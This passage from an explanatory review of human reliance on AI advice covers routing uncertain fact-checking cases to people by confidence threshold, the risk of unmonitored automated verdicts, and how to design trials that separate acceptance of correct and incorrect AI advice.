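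The estimate of trustworthiness is the weakest part of the design. It began at 0.925 in every session because the underlying model had scored that on a general knowledge test, so every user started with "too little" trust, whatever the chatbot's ability at legal or financial work. A system that starts this high could reassure people who had good reason to be careful. Ding and colleagues identify this problem, and they designed the study to find faults in the system, not to measure its effect on users. A company that wants people to use its product more would also have an incentive to set the starting estimate high.

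### Choosing which cases a person sees

Instead of persuading people to rely on a system at the right times, designers can make that decision for them. They can let the AI decide some cases and send the others to people. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking results to work out where to draw the line. If the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x, and its figures are accurate, its own verdict will be right with probability

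max(x, 1 − x)

A person should get the case only if a person would do better than that. The first stage of the experiment gave these estimates:

| AI's figure for "true" | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides after seeing the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added something when the AI was unsure and made things worse when it was confident. The best rule was to send them the statements with a figure between 33% and 69% and automate the rest. The predicted accuracy of each arrangement was:

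| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People see the AI's figure for every statement | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its help | 75.1% |

The second experiment's results were within 1.6 points of the predictions it tested. Showing people the AI's figure on the difficult cases made no detectable difference, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving AI only the parts of a task it does better, but only three of the experiments they reviewed used such a fixed division.

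These participants relied too little on the AI when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. When participants said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

This result is consistent with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice, because a person can give a confident AI too little weight on average and still accept many of its errors. The participants also saw an accurate probability for every statement and learned the right answer afterwards, advantages that few users have.

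The main danger of dividing the work is that nobody looks at the automated cases. If a system assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 automated verdicts and that figure is accurate, about 50 will be wrong. If the material changes and the system's accuracy falls to 70%, about 300 will be wrong, but the confidence scores will stay the same. People would have to check a random sample of automated cases to notice, and even that may be slow, as it was with the Massachusetts essays.

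The best way to divide work between people and AI also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still check some of the statements, but the gain over full automation would be negligible. This estimate applies to checking facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, with all errors counted equally. When one error could kill someone, designers would need to weigh errors by their harm before deciding which cases to automate.

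### How to test a design

A trial should record separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because a single figure for reliance can fall when people reject more errors or when they reject all advice. It also needs a group that works without AI. Without that group, the meal experiment would have shown that forcing designs help people resist wrong advice, but not that people without AI are much better at avoiding the same mistakes.

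*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A design that reduces overreliance on those questions may not help a teacher reviewing AI-written comments in which some sentences are good and others are subtly mistaken.

Researchers should also measure reliance on tasks where the system has not changed. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two invented crops would need. Participants had a simple rule for one crop and had to work out the other themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the difficult crop, people also delegated fewer predictions about the easy one, although the AI's predictions there were still the best possible. Pointing out a weakness in one function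 could therefore make people reject good advice from another.

Finally, the trial should include both failures that people have practised on and failures they have never met. Suppose a new screen for an essay grader highlights short essays, a known weakness, and a trial produces these invented results:

| How often teachers accept | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores | 95% | 93% |
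| Wrong scores on short essays (familiar) | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong scores on essays written as letters (unfamiliar) | 70% | 80% |

Teachers might trust the unhighlighted essays more, as people did in Cabrera's experiment when an item had no note. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong and 40 of those are on short essays. Highlighting the short essays then reduces the number of wrong scores that teachers accept from 35 to 20. If the school later assigns more letters, so that only 10 of the 50 wrong scores are on short essays, teachers will accept 35 wrong scores with or without highlighting, but with it they will also reject 19 more correct scores. A trial that used only short essays would not have revealed this.
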